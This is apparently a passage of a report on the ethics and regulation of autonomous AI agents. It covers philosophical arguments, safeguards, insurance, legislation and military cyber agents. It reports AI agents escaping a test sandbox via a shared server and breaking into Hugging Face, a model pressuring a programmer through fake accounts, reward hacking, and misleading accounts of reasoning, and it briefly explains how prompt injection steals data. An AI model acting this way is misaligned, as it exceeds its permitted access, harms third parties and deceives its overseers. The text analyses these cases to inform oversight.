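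Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, use that objection to argue against building the most autonomous agents at all. All four researchers worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into 17 months later. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The more control people give up to an agent, the greater the risk to people.
2. People give up all control to a fully autonomous agent, meaning one that can write and run its own code beyond the limits they have set.
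3. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against that risk.
4. Developers should therefore not build fully autonomous agents.

This does not rule out less autonomous agents. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish five levels of autonomy according to what the model controls. The table illustrates them with examples from a charity.

| Level | What the model controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Only its own text | Drafts a thank-you letter |
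| Router | Which of a few fixed paths a program follows | Sends each email to the finance team or the volunteer team |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what details | Looks up a donor's address |
| Multi-step agent | Which tools to use, in what order, and when to stop | Works with approved tools until the sign-up page loads |
| Fully autonomous agent | All of this, plus writing and running new code | Writes and runs its own program to rebuild the page |

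To support the first premise, Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and news reports. They grouped the claims under 14 values, such as privacy and efficiency, and considered how each would change from one level of autonomy to the next. By reasoning about the risks rather than measuring them, they concluded that risk rises with autonomy for nine of the values, including safety and security, and that the effect is mixed for the other five. But for one of the nine, how humanlike an agent seems, they say that every level carries the risk.

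At the lower levels, the danger depends more on what the model can affect than on how much it decides. A router adds almost no risk when it sorts email, but a good deal when it decides whether a pump runs at a waterworks. A single tool call that can delete the donor database is more dangerous than a fully autonomous agent on a spare computer with no network connection. The first premise is therefore plausible only when comparing agents with the same tools and access.

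Giving up human control may sometimes lower the risk, because people can be slower or less reliable than the agent. For example, an agent may be able to disconnect an infected machine at three in the morning without waiting for staff to wake up. Human review can also fail to provide real control. Checking 1,000 actions a day at 30 seconds each takes more than eight hours, and a tired reviewer who approves everything delays the work without making it safer.

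The premise that more autonomy brings more risk is most convincing for the step to the top level, where an agent writes its own code. At lower levels, developers control which code an agent can run, so they can block routes to outside systems in advance. An agent that writes its own code can open a route nobody foresaw, as OpenAI's agents did through a shared server. But in OpenAI's experiments, a better harness and instructions sharply reduced attacks on outside systems, so the risk doesn't depend on the level of autonomy alone.

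The best defense of agents is to question what counts as fully autonomous. By the table's description, any agent that writes and runs code qualifies. That includes many ordinary programming agents, which have clear benefits, so the third premise is false of them. By the stricter definition in the second premise, only an agent whose code can go beyond its owner's limits qualifies. Hardly anyone defends deploying such an agent on purpose, but a developer who expects a sandbox to hold, as OpenAI did, may have one without knowing it.

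Mitchell and colleagues also recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. This is a good reason to keep people in charge of decisions that could start a war, but a weak one for having them approve every program an agent runs. *Who's Accountable When AI Agents Go Rogue?* (2025), a commentary from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, draws the milder conclusion that safeguards should match an agent's degree of autonomy.

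### Risks to people who never agreed

Nobody at Hugging Face agreed to take part in OpenAI's exercises. Nor did the programmer whom Claude Mythos 5 pressured through fake accounts agree to help test it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling", as Fortune (2026) reported. The moral objection behind that charge has these steps:

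1. An agent with access to real systems can harm people who neither own it nor use it.
2. Many of these people gain nothing from its work and never agreed to the risk.
3. It is wrong to impose a risk on such people for somebody else's benefit.
4. Deploying the agent is therefore wrong.

The 2026 incidents clearly support the first premise. Philosophers disagree mostly about the third. Suppose agents that repair hospital networks lower the yearly risk of death by one in a million for each of a country's 50 million people. The agents also sometimes damage networks abroad, which raises that risk by one in 10 million for each of 100 million people there. On average the agents prevent 50 deaths a year and cause 10, so deploying them is better if we add up the risks to everyone.

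The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to adding up risks in this way. He argues that people have a moral right not to have others put them at risk. Almost any action carries some risk to others, so an absolute right would make ordinary life impossible. He therefore accepts putting a person at risk if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The people abroad get no advantage from the repairs, so the deployment fails his test. If the agents also repaired hospitals abroad, with the same benefit, each person there would gain ten times as much safety as they lost, and the deployment could pass.

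Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an act. They compare one person's complaint with another's instead of adding complaints together. This makes risk difficult for them, because if they judge complaints after the event, someone who died because of a deployment has a stronger complaint than any of the millions of people who each gained a little convenience. By that reasoning even air travel looks wrong, because planes occasionally crash onto people on the ground.

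Johann Frick and some other contractualists therefore judge complaints before the outcome is known, and give each one less weight the less likely the harm is. In the hospital example, a person abroad could complain of a one-in-10-million risk, while a person at home would lose a one-in-a-million chance of benefiting if the agents stopped. Frick's approach would probably permit the deployment that Hansson's test rules out. Even philosophers who refuse to trade one person's life for another's convenience therefore disagree about the third premise.

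Supporters of deployment can also point to driving and flying. Road traffic kills about 1.2 million people a year, or roughly one person in 7,000. Many of them are pedestrians who never agreed to the risk, yet few people think driving is wrong.

Hansson's test explains much of the difference. Nearly everyone benefits from roads, including people who never drive but need ambulances and food deliveries. Drivers mostly impose similar risks on one another, and they need licences and usually insurance. The risks of flying are less reciprocal, but people under a flight path still benefit from an economy that depends on air travel, and strict safety rules protect them. By contrast, an AI developer generally needs no licence to run a hacking test, and the small hospital it puts at risk imposes no comparable risk in return.

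The size of the worst accident also matters, because comparing individual risks can make a deployment look safer than it is. Suppose a deployment has a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Each person's yearly risk of dying in it would be one in 100,000, less than a tenth of the average risk from traffic. But traffic deaths happen a few at a time and leave hospitals working, whereas a catastrophe on that scale would also ruin the lives of many survivors.

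The best answer to the second premise is that outsiders often do benefit. Anyone who uses Firefox is safer because agents found flaws in it. This benefit helps justify searching for flaws, but not running hacking tests that put strangers at risk.

### Can anyone answer for what an agent does?

*The responsibility gap*, a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias, describes a different moral problem. Matthias argues that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have control over it, which requires knowing how it will behave. A machine that learns can change its own behaviour as it runs, until neither its maker nor its operator can predict it. In one of his examples, a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. Matthias concludes that blaming the maker would be unjust, because the maker could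 not have predicted this. He thinks society can either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility for what they do.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned the gap into an argument against deployment:

1. An army may use a weapon only if somebody can justly be responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. Nobody can be responsible for deaths that a truly autonomous weapon decides to cause. Its designers and commander did not make the decision, and it makes little sense to hold a machine responsible.
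3. Armies should therefore not use such weapons.

Sparrow imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He thinks armies owe even their enemies enough respect that someone must answer for killing them, and that killing people when no one answers for it treats them "like vermin". He does not apply this argument to weapons that only find their own way to a target a person has chosen.

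His first premise concerns deaths in war, so it applies most directly to a military agent that cuts off a hospital's power, and less easily to an agent that breaks a charity's website. Matthias himself accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, such as the loss of a remote-controlled vehicle in a sandstorm on Mars, and that society then shares the cost.

The usual reply is that a person can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing exactly what will happen. Drunk drivers don't know whom they will hit, but they chose to drive. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) similarly holds that whoever delegates authority to a hacking agent remains responsible for its foreseeable actions. After the incidents of 2026, those actions include exceeding its limits. Even Matthias concedes in a footnote that a maker might be responsible for selling a learning machine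 without properly advertising its dangers.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that the responsibility gap applies to AI agents because users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over them. But responsibility doesn't normally require complete control. Employers can't completely control their staff, yet they can still be at fault for giving a dangerous job to someone they know to be unreliable.

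Most people seem inclined to blame developers too. In experiments described in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants held developers causally responsible even when they thought the AI had played the leading part. They judged a developer that skipped safety evaluations much like one that ignored the results for profit. These findings don't establish who deserves blame, but they make it less likely that companies will escape it by pointing to their agents' autonomy.

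A smaller gap remains for harm that a careful owner could not have foreseen, or that several owners' agents cause together. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) warns that responsibility becomes difficult to assign when agents trigger one another's behaviour. This was a minor problem at Hugging Face, since the agents all belonged to OpenAI. Deciding who was to blame would have been harder if agents from three companies had each taken one harmless-looking step towards the same break-in.

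Some philosophers suggest that a senior officer could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a weapon does. The victims' families would then have somebody to question, though it is unclear whether the officer would deserve the blame. Sparrow considers requiring a person to approve each use of lethal force, but he expects this to work only for a time. Armies want autonomous weapons partly because war is getting faster, and that speed would also lead them to drop the approvals.

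Pope Leo XIV called machines tools, not persons, in an address to AI researchers on October 30, 2026, which the Vatican published as *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*. In the English text quoted in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*, he warned that legal personhood for AI "risks obscuring human responsibility" and leaving victims to confront "a faceless entity". He also insisted on human oversight of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force.

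For Matthias, the machine's unpredictability creates the responsibility gap. The Pope worries that people will create one by treating a machine as a person, much as Air Canada tried with its chatbot. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) has the opposite concern, that responsibility for agents may already be spread too thinly to have much effect, and it treats personhood as a set of obligations that society can assign where this is useful. The Pope also asked for institutions that can examine decisions about AI and provide remedies, according to Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026). Without them, a victim may know who is responsible but have no way to get a remedy.

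### What if nobody can recall the agent?

Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, but it could not make anyone unlearn what was in the private code the agents downloaded. Critics fear a much larger mistake of the same kind, and their argument goes like this:

1. If an agent spreads copies of itself widely enough, nobody may be able to remove them all.
2. Societies usually make a technology safe by correcting their mistakes, which they can't do if a mistake is permanent.
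3. Developers should therefore avoid deployments that could lead to such a mistake, even when they don't know how likely it is.

The first premise is plausible but untested, and whether it holds depends on the agent. In *The Rise of the AI-Enabled Agentic Internet*, published in Communications of the ACM, entrepreneur Faisal Hoque says a developer can build an off switch for a particular application, but nobody can build one for all AI. For an open-weight model, the irreversible step may be publishing the weights, long before any agent spreads by itself.

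The conclusion is a version of the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN environmental summit in 1992, holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Economists make a related argument that waiting is valuable if it provides information before an irreversible choice.

Suppose a company would gain $10 million by deploying an agent now instead of after a year of tests. There is a 2% chance that the agent would spread beyond recall and cost $1 billion, and the tests would show whether it would. Deploying now has an expected loss of $20 million, twice the gain, so the company should wait. If it could instead recall the agent within a day, at a cost of $1 million, the expected loss would be only $20,000 and it should deploy now. The chance of a mistake is 2% in both cases, but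 in the second the company could reverse the mistake for less than it gains by deploying now.

The main objection to the precautionary argument is that it also counts against leaving systems undefended. If criminals shut down a hospital and a patient dies, that harm is irreversible too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a strict precautionary principle forbids every option, because doing nothing is also dangerous. A hospital that rejects a repairing agent because it might misbehave accepts a higher chance of an attack.

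This means precaution can't justify banning every agent, but it can still favour some defences over others. An agent that repairs flaws on its owner's machines and cannot copy itself protects the hospital without much risk of spreading. Manual controls and paper records protect it against both criminals and runaway agents. Even Dubber and Lazar, who fear that military agents could cause a catastrophe, recommend research into defensive AI along with such non-digital backups. Precaution is a much stronger objection to a cyber dead hand, because its owner would have to design it to survive being cut off.

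### How well do developers understand their agents?

The last argument concerns knowledge:

1. A developer should give an agent access to important systems only if it can predict, at least roughly, how the agent will behave there.
2. Developers can't yet do this for their most capable agents.
3. They should therefore not give those agents such access.

Some evidence for the second premise comes from the developers' own staff. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report of November 24, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe anyone can safely release the companies' most powerful internal models, which have been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests.

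The sources gave two main reasons not to deploy autonomous agents. One is that more capable models get better at reward hacking. The other is that developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch dangerous plans, but the most advanced models show less of that reasoning, and some have given misleading accounts of it. Some staff think researchers can fix these problems, some would keep the best models for internal use, and others would stop training new ones.

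Anonymous sources are hard to check, and people with serious worries may be more willing than their colleagues to talk to a reporter. "Many employees" could also mean a small share of the staff. But these people know models that outsiders can't examine, and some researchers have made similar criticisms under their own names. Marks, a researcher quoted by Fortune (2026), said developers have no reliable way to align such systems, only methods that can "nudge" them towards better behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests.

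OpenAI replied to Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. In August, Anthropic had argued that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

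These replies show the companies take the problem seriously, but neither claims it can now predict what its agents will do. Anthropic's point about internal models strengthens the objection, since a model too unpredictable to release may also be too unpredictable to use internally.

The best reply challenges the first premise. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it acts on the body, because long experience had shown what it did to patients. Similarly, a developer that knows how often an agent does serious harm doesn't have to explain every action the agent takes. Safeguards can then reduce that rate. For instance, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI planned to limit GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first.

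This reply is right in principle but hard to use for rare disasters. If an agent completes n independent test runs without a serious failure, statisticians can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below

3/n

To show that serious failures occur in fewer than one in a million runs, a developer would need about 3 million runs without one. Large developers can run that many tests, but the result is useful only if the tests resemble real work, and models increasingly recognise tests. The developer would also need new evidence for each new model, and the leading companies now release several a year.

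The argument is therefore strongest when failures are rare and severe. A month's trial can show a small company whether an agent often breaks its website, but it can't show whether the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of disabling a power grid.

### Which deployments the arguments rule out

None of the five arguments justifies banning every autonomous agent. The argument from rising risk comes closest because it applies to all agents to some degree, but a large benefit may justify a small added risk. The argument from insufficient understanding applies to any highly capable agent with access to important systems, but only until developers can predict its behaviour well enough. The arguments from consent, responsibility and irreversibility depend more on how people use the agent. The table compares five uses.

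| Use | Strongest objections |
|---|---|
| An agent proposes repairs to its owner's software, and staff review each one | None strong enough to rule it out |
| An agent repairs a hospital's network without approval | Rising risk and insufficient understanding; patients bear the risk but also benefit |
| Agents take part in a hacking test that can reach the internet | Consent and insufficient understanding |
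| A state's agent attacks foreign networks but remains under its control | Consent, and responsibility if people die |
| A military agent spreads by itself and keeps working when its owner can't reach it | All five |

A closed test raises few of these objections, but it can reach the internet without anyone deciding that it should, as OpenAI's July exercises did.

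## Under what conditions might deployment be acceptable?

Many people on both sides of this debate would allow deployment under certain conditions. Some conditions apply to the agent, such as a limit on what it can reach, and others to its owner, such as a licence requirement. The Hugging Face intrusion is a useful test of all of them because OpenAI nominally had some of these safeguards already.

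### How much human control?

Under a 2023 proposal for military cyber agents, the degree of human control would depend on context. An agent that looks for one known type of machine inside a closed network, as Stuxnet did, could work mostly alone. On the open internet, where soldiers and civilians often use the same systems, a person would have to judge whom an attack might harm. People would also decide when to answer an attack and with how much force, because these decisions are partly political. Operators would need training and systems they can understand.

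The same idea suits civilian agents. A charity could let an agent correct spelling on its website without asking, but require approval for any change to the donor database.

The main objection is that agents act too fast for people to supervise. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. A person approving them one by one, without a break, would have had about 12 seconds for each. Oversight is also getting harder with recent models, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

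People cannot approve every action, but they can set limits beforehand and step in when an agent reaches one. Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions a day and one in 100,000 needs approval. That leaves 100 decisions a day, which would take one person a little over eight hours at five minutes each. Waiting for approval would delay those actions, and any dangerous action that the limits fail to flag could still cause harm.

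OpenAI's agents had no legitimate reason to contact outside systems during the July tests, so a rule that paused any agent that did so would have interrupted very little proper work. But the rule would have helped only if staff had acted on it. In June they learned that agents had taken control of a shared server, and they let the test continue. A rule that automatically stopped the test until a senior manager approved a restart would have had a better chance of preventing the attack, though each false alarm would have delayed testing by some days.

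### Judging an agent before it starts

Setting limits in advance requires some way to assess what an agent might do. In a chapter of the volume by Liivoja and Väljataga, Daniel Trusilo and Thomas Burri adapt a checklist of 37 points that they and their colleagues had developed for robots. They want to apply it to "disembodied" systems, meaning autonomous software that doesn't control a robot. Some points, such as the system's appearance, no longer matter. Others need a new meaning:

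- **Limits in time and space:** a robot can stay inside a fence, but software needs boundaries that make sense on a network.
- **Lethality:** software carries no weapons, but it could kill by making a self-driving car accelerate into pedestrians.
- **Effects on the public:** people can see a robot coming, while software may affect them without their knowing it exists.
- **Responsibility:** a robot has parts with serial numbers. Software can hide inside another program or copy itself, which makes its owner harder to find.

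Trusilo and Burri also widen the meaning of harm to include delays and malfunctions that could lead to physical injury. The stricter questions meant for weapons would therefore apply even to an agent that only slows a hospital's computers.

Reliability is the hardest point to assess, particularly if the software learns. The *Tallinn Manual* concludes that a significant change to a weapon requires a new legal review. An agent that changes its own behaviour might therefore no longer be the weapon that lawyers approved. Repeating the review after every change would be slow and expensive, and a state in a hurry might skip it.

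One question on the checklist, whether systems could behave unexpectedly when they interact, applies to software unchanged. OpenAI would have benefited from asking it before July, since its agents drew one another into the attack. But answering it properly would have required experiments with many agents at once. A company that tested agents only one at a time could have marked the question as answered and missed the problem.

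### Limits on what an agent can reach

Security specialists have long recommended least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its job requires. An agent that repairs a charity's sign-up page needs the page's files but not the donors' bank details. Least privilege limits the damage whether the agent misbehaves, makes a mistake or falls for a trick.

Csernatoni and Pawlak point to what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An agent is especially dangerous if it can read private information, take in material from strangers, and send messages or files outside the organisation. A stranger can then hide an instruction in a web page or email that gets the agent to send out the private information. Removing any one of the three abilities blocks this kind of theft but makes the agent less useful. If an assistant can't send email, for example, someone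 else has to send the replies it drafts.

Access limits can also fail. In February 2026 Microsoft confirmed that its Copilot assistant had summarised confidential emails for weeks despite rules against it. Csernatoni and Pawlak attribute the failure to a coding error, not to the assistant's intent. Organisations therefore need to check that their limits work. It is also safer not to connect an agent to sensitive data than to connect it and instruct it not to read the data.

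Least privilege is probably the condition most likely to have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents were meant to work alone, so they had little need for a shared file server. Separate storage would have cost more to run, but it would have removed their first message board, which gave them an easy way to share what they found. It might not have been enough, because some of the agents were good at breaking through internal barriers too.

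#### Dangerous tests without the internet

Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October 2026. Such a rule would have prevented the July incident at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately put its test online. However, offline tests are less realistic, and building a convincing imitation of the internet takes months.

But the rule alone would not have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had no permission to use the internet, and Anthropic's models broke into real systems while its testers believed the models were offline. A useful rule would require someone to check the isolation independently before and during each test. For the most capable hacking agents, developers could use machines with no physical connection to an outside network. Staff would have to carry software and results in and out, but a wrong setting could no longer put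 an agent online.

#### Agents that identify themselves

Another proposal is to give every agent a digital identity that is hard to forge and keep a log of its actions. Csernatoni and Pawlak use Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026, to show why this might matter. It soon had more than 1.5 million agent accounts but about 17,000 human operators, or nearly 90 agents per person. If one of those agents attacked a website, the victim would want to know who operated it.

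OpenAI took until July 20 to match the stolen credentials to Hugging Face's report. If the agents had been clearly identified, Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI as soon as it noticed the intruders. But an agent that uses stolen credentials is unlikely to identify itself, so identification works best for agents that already follow the rules. Websites could turn away all unidentified visitors, but that would force people to prove they are human and make anonymous browsing harder.

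### Investigations, licences and insurance

All the conditions so far rely on the company running the agent to apply them properly. Outsiders could check this after an incident, before a deployment, or when pricing the company's insurance.

METR wants AI companies to log serious misbehaviour and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst cases. According to The Decoder, investigators would ask what motives drove the agents, whether training had rewarded those motives, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would need to interview staff and search the training data. They might also retrain a model without part of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This work takes time and exposes trade secrets, and retraining a large model is expensive.

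Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack was narrower. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to the restrictions OpenAI had placed on the investigators. They wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and suggested making this compulsory for incidents above a certain severity.

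Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses as well as crashes. When agents got online from a closed test in May, that was a near miss, and investigating it might have prevented the attack in July. If OpenAI had been required to report it, someone outside the team would have asked how it happened before the agents tried again.

Licensing lets a regulator refuse permission before an agent is deployed. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI publicly supported licensing for powerful models around 2023. The political mood in Washington later turned against strict rules. Licensing also favours large companies. If compliance costs $2 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.02% of it on compliance, while one with $10 million spends 20%.

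Whether a licence would help depends largely on what it covers. A licence to release models would not have applied to the main model, which OpenAI never meant to release, but a licence to run dangerous tests, like the permits laboratories need for some deadly viruses, would have. An inspector might then have noticed that thousands of agents shared a server.

Insurance gives a company a financial reason to be careful. Suppose a company's tests have a 5% yearly chance of causing a break-in that costs outsiders $10 million. An insurer has to charge at least $500,000 a year to cover this. If better isolation cuts the chance to 1%, the minimum falls to $100,000, so the company gains if the isolation costs less than $400,000 a year. This works only if the law makes the company liable, since otherwise it has little to insure against.

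Insurers are also poor at covering disasters that affect many customers at once. After NotPetya, Lloyd's of London told insurers in its market to exclude some losses caused by state-backed attacks from their cyber policies. The American nuclear industry offers a partial model, because power companies must buy private insurance and also contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than the insurance covers. Compulsory insurance would mainly have compensated Hugging Face faster. It would have prevented the break-in only if the insurer had inspected OpenAI's tests and insisted on changes.

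### What governments have proposed

As of early December 2026, no American federal law requires approval for frontier models, the most capable AI models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The table compares these proposals with European law and a British plan for an international agreement.

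| Proposal or law | Legal status | Main provisions | Would it have covered the July tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, since revised; not law | Evaluations and power to block a model, but no binding federal safety standards | Only if it reached internal testing |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill from December 3, 2026; not law | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Its release rule probably would not |
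| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft; not law | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | More likely, if evaluators could watch tests |
| EU AI Act | In force, with its duties for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Bans on a few uses and duties for high-risk systems | Probably not, since the main model was never on the market |
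| Manchester Compact | British proposal for 2027; no legal force | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, beneficial use | Only if governments turned it into binding rules |

The FRONTIER Act has supporters in both parties. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the original bill went to House committees on July 23. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that this version would have allowed emergency orders against a model posing an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. A developer could have demanded a quick hearing at which the government had to justify the order. The original bill would also have stopped states from imposing their own new duties on catastrophic risk. Transformer reports that none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

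An emergency order is useful only if officials know there is an emergency, and in July even OpenAI didn't know. The same is true of a separate House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, described in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, came closer to the actual problem in August when he pushed to add rules on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

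In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas. Senator Adam Schiff later introduced the MONITOR Act, as Targeted News Service reported. Such monitors could have made a difference at OpenAI, where the warning signs were visible for two months, but only if they had the authority to stop a test or report it. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Such limits could give defenders time to catch up, but they would delay useful models as well as dangerous ones.

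Any approval system also needs enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a requirement to assess models before release is effective only to the extent that the responsible agency can keep up. If five companies each release four models a year and an assessment takes one team six weeks, the agency needs at least three teams working all year. With fewer, it must either delay some releases or approve some models without a full assessment.

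The US government has already restricted models without a dedicated law. Csernatoni and Pawlak write that in mid-2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, which in effect disabled them for everyone. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) criticises improvised restrictions that lack due process and sees them as a reason for legislation.

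#### Europe's gap and Britain's plan

Europe has more law, but Csernatoni and Pawlak, writing for the think tank Carnegie Europe, argue that it is poorly suited to agents. The AI Act regulates particular uses and has no separate category for agents. It also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover the state agents that worry Dubber and Lazar most.

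A second gap is that European certification mostly assesses a product before it goes on sale, which works for software that behaves the same way every time. An agent may pass the assessment and behave differently a month later, after it gets a new tool or reads a malicious web page. Csernatoni and Pawlak want organisations that use agents to monitor them continuously, record their actions and be able to suspend them. They also want shared channels for reporting strange behaviour, so officials can tell an isolated fault from the start of a wider attack. A large bank could probably manage all this, but a small town's water company would need help.

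In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by his office on November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to seek an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that he wants international principles before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had called for a law in September.

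This order makes some sense because an agent can cross a border in seconds and strict rules in one country may push developers elsewhere. But a G20 agreement would have to include the United States, China and Russia, so negotiations could take years or produce only vague principles. Meanwhile, Britain would have no new powers over tests on its own territory.

### Should states ban military cyber agents?

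A ban would apply to the agents that raise the strongest objections, those that attack on their own and may be impossible to recall. An agent that escapes could harm every country, including its owner, so even rivals share an interest in not building one. A treaty would also give officials and engineers who oppose such a weapon a legal reason to refuse to work on it. Csernatoni and Pawlak suggest that the EU press for international limits, with clear red lines around hospitals, other essential civilian services and the systems that control nuclear weapons.

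Dubber and Lazar doubt that a ban would work. Supporters can point to the treaties that limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but Dubber and Lazar see several differences:

- Cyber weapons are cheap and deniable, so more governments will want them.
- Inspectors can't easily verify a ban, because a state would ruin its weapon by showing them how it works.
- Code spreads in a way that uranium doesn't. A group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, and others soon used them.
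- Criminals and rogue states would ignore the ban, while defenders might relax because they thought it protected them.

The point about verification is the strongest. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. A few servers would be much easier to hide than that programme was. The worry about complacency is weaker, because governments can sign a treaty and still pay for better defences, as they do with biological weapons.

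These objections also count less against a narrow rule than a complete ban. States could agree not to deploy self-spreading agents that they can't reliably stop. Nobody could fully verify compliance with that either, but a state has its own reasons to comply, since it would be among the victims if it lost control. A rule against attacking hospitals doesn't require anyone to inspect weapons, because the victims can see the damage, though they may struggle to prove who caused it. Neither rule would have affected the July intrusion, which came from a private company's test.

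### Limiting the spread and the damage

Dubber and Lazar recommend three measures instead of a ban: making military agents harder to obtain, improving defences against them, and preparing essential services to work without their computers.

Under the first part, governments should avoid leaking offensive tools or giving such agents to allied militias and hacking groups, which may be careless with them. Researchers should consider the risks before publishing the weights of a model that can carry out attacks by itself, because the weights alone might be enough for someone to rebuild the weapon. These limits would slow some useful research. They also depend on secretive states restraining themselves, so they share some of the weaknesses that Dubber and Lazar find in a ban.

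Their second recommendation is research on tools that detect unusual activity in power and water systems, detect an agent's early attempts to copy itself, and lure it into decoy networks where defenders can study it. None of these tools needs to attack anyone else's machines, but a false alarm could do harm if it led a tool to shut down a working pump.

The third part, resilience, helps against any attacker. Operators would divide their networks into segments so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the rest. Suppose a water company has 20 pumping stations on a single network, and an intruder who gets in can disable them all. If the company splits the stations into five groups of four, and an intruder who gets into one group has a 10% chance of getting into each of the others, the expected loss falls from 20 stations to 5.6. The benefit shrinks if the same faulty software protects every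 group, because an intruder could then use one flaw to get into all of them.

Dubber and Lazar also want manual controls, paper copies of critical records, and recovery plans that don't need the network. Engineers could restore Ukraine's power in 2015 only because the manual switches still existed and they knew how to use them. To keep this option, operators must pay for equipment and training that may go unused for years. They have long known about most of these measures but often neglected them because of the cost.

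Stronger divisions inside Hugging Face's network might have limited how far OpenAI's agents got, though they would not have stopped the agents from trying. Hugging Face would also have had to pay for protection against a risk that somebody else created. This problem is worse for hospitals and small towns, which Csernatoni and Pawlak expect to be among the most vulnerable targets. They argue that such places need direct support as well as rules, since rules don't provide the money for a backup generator or a second technician.
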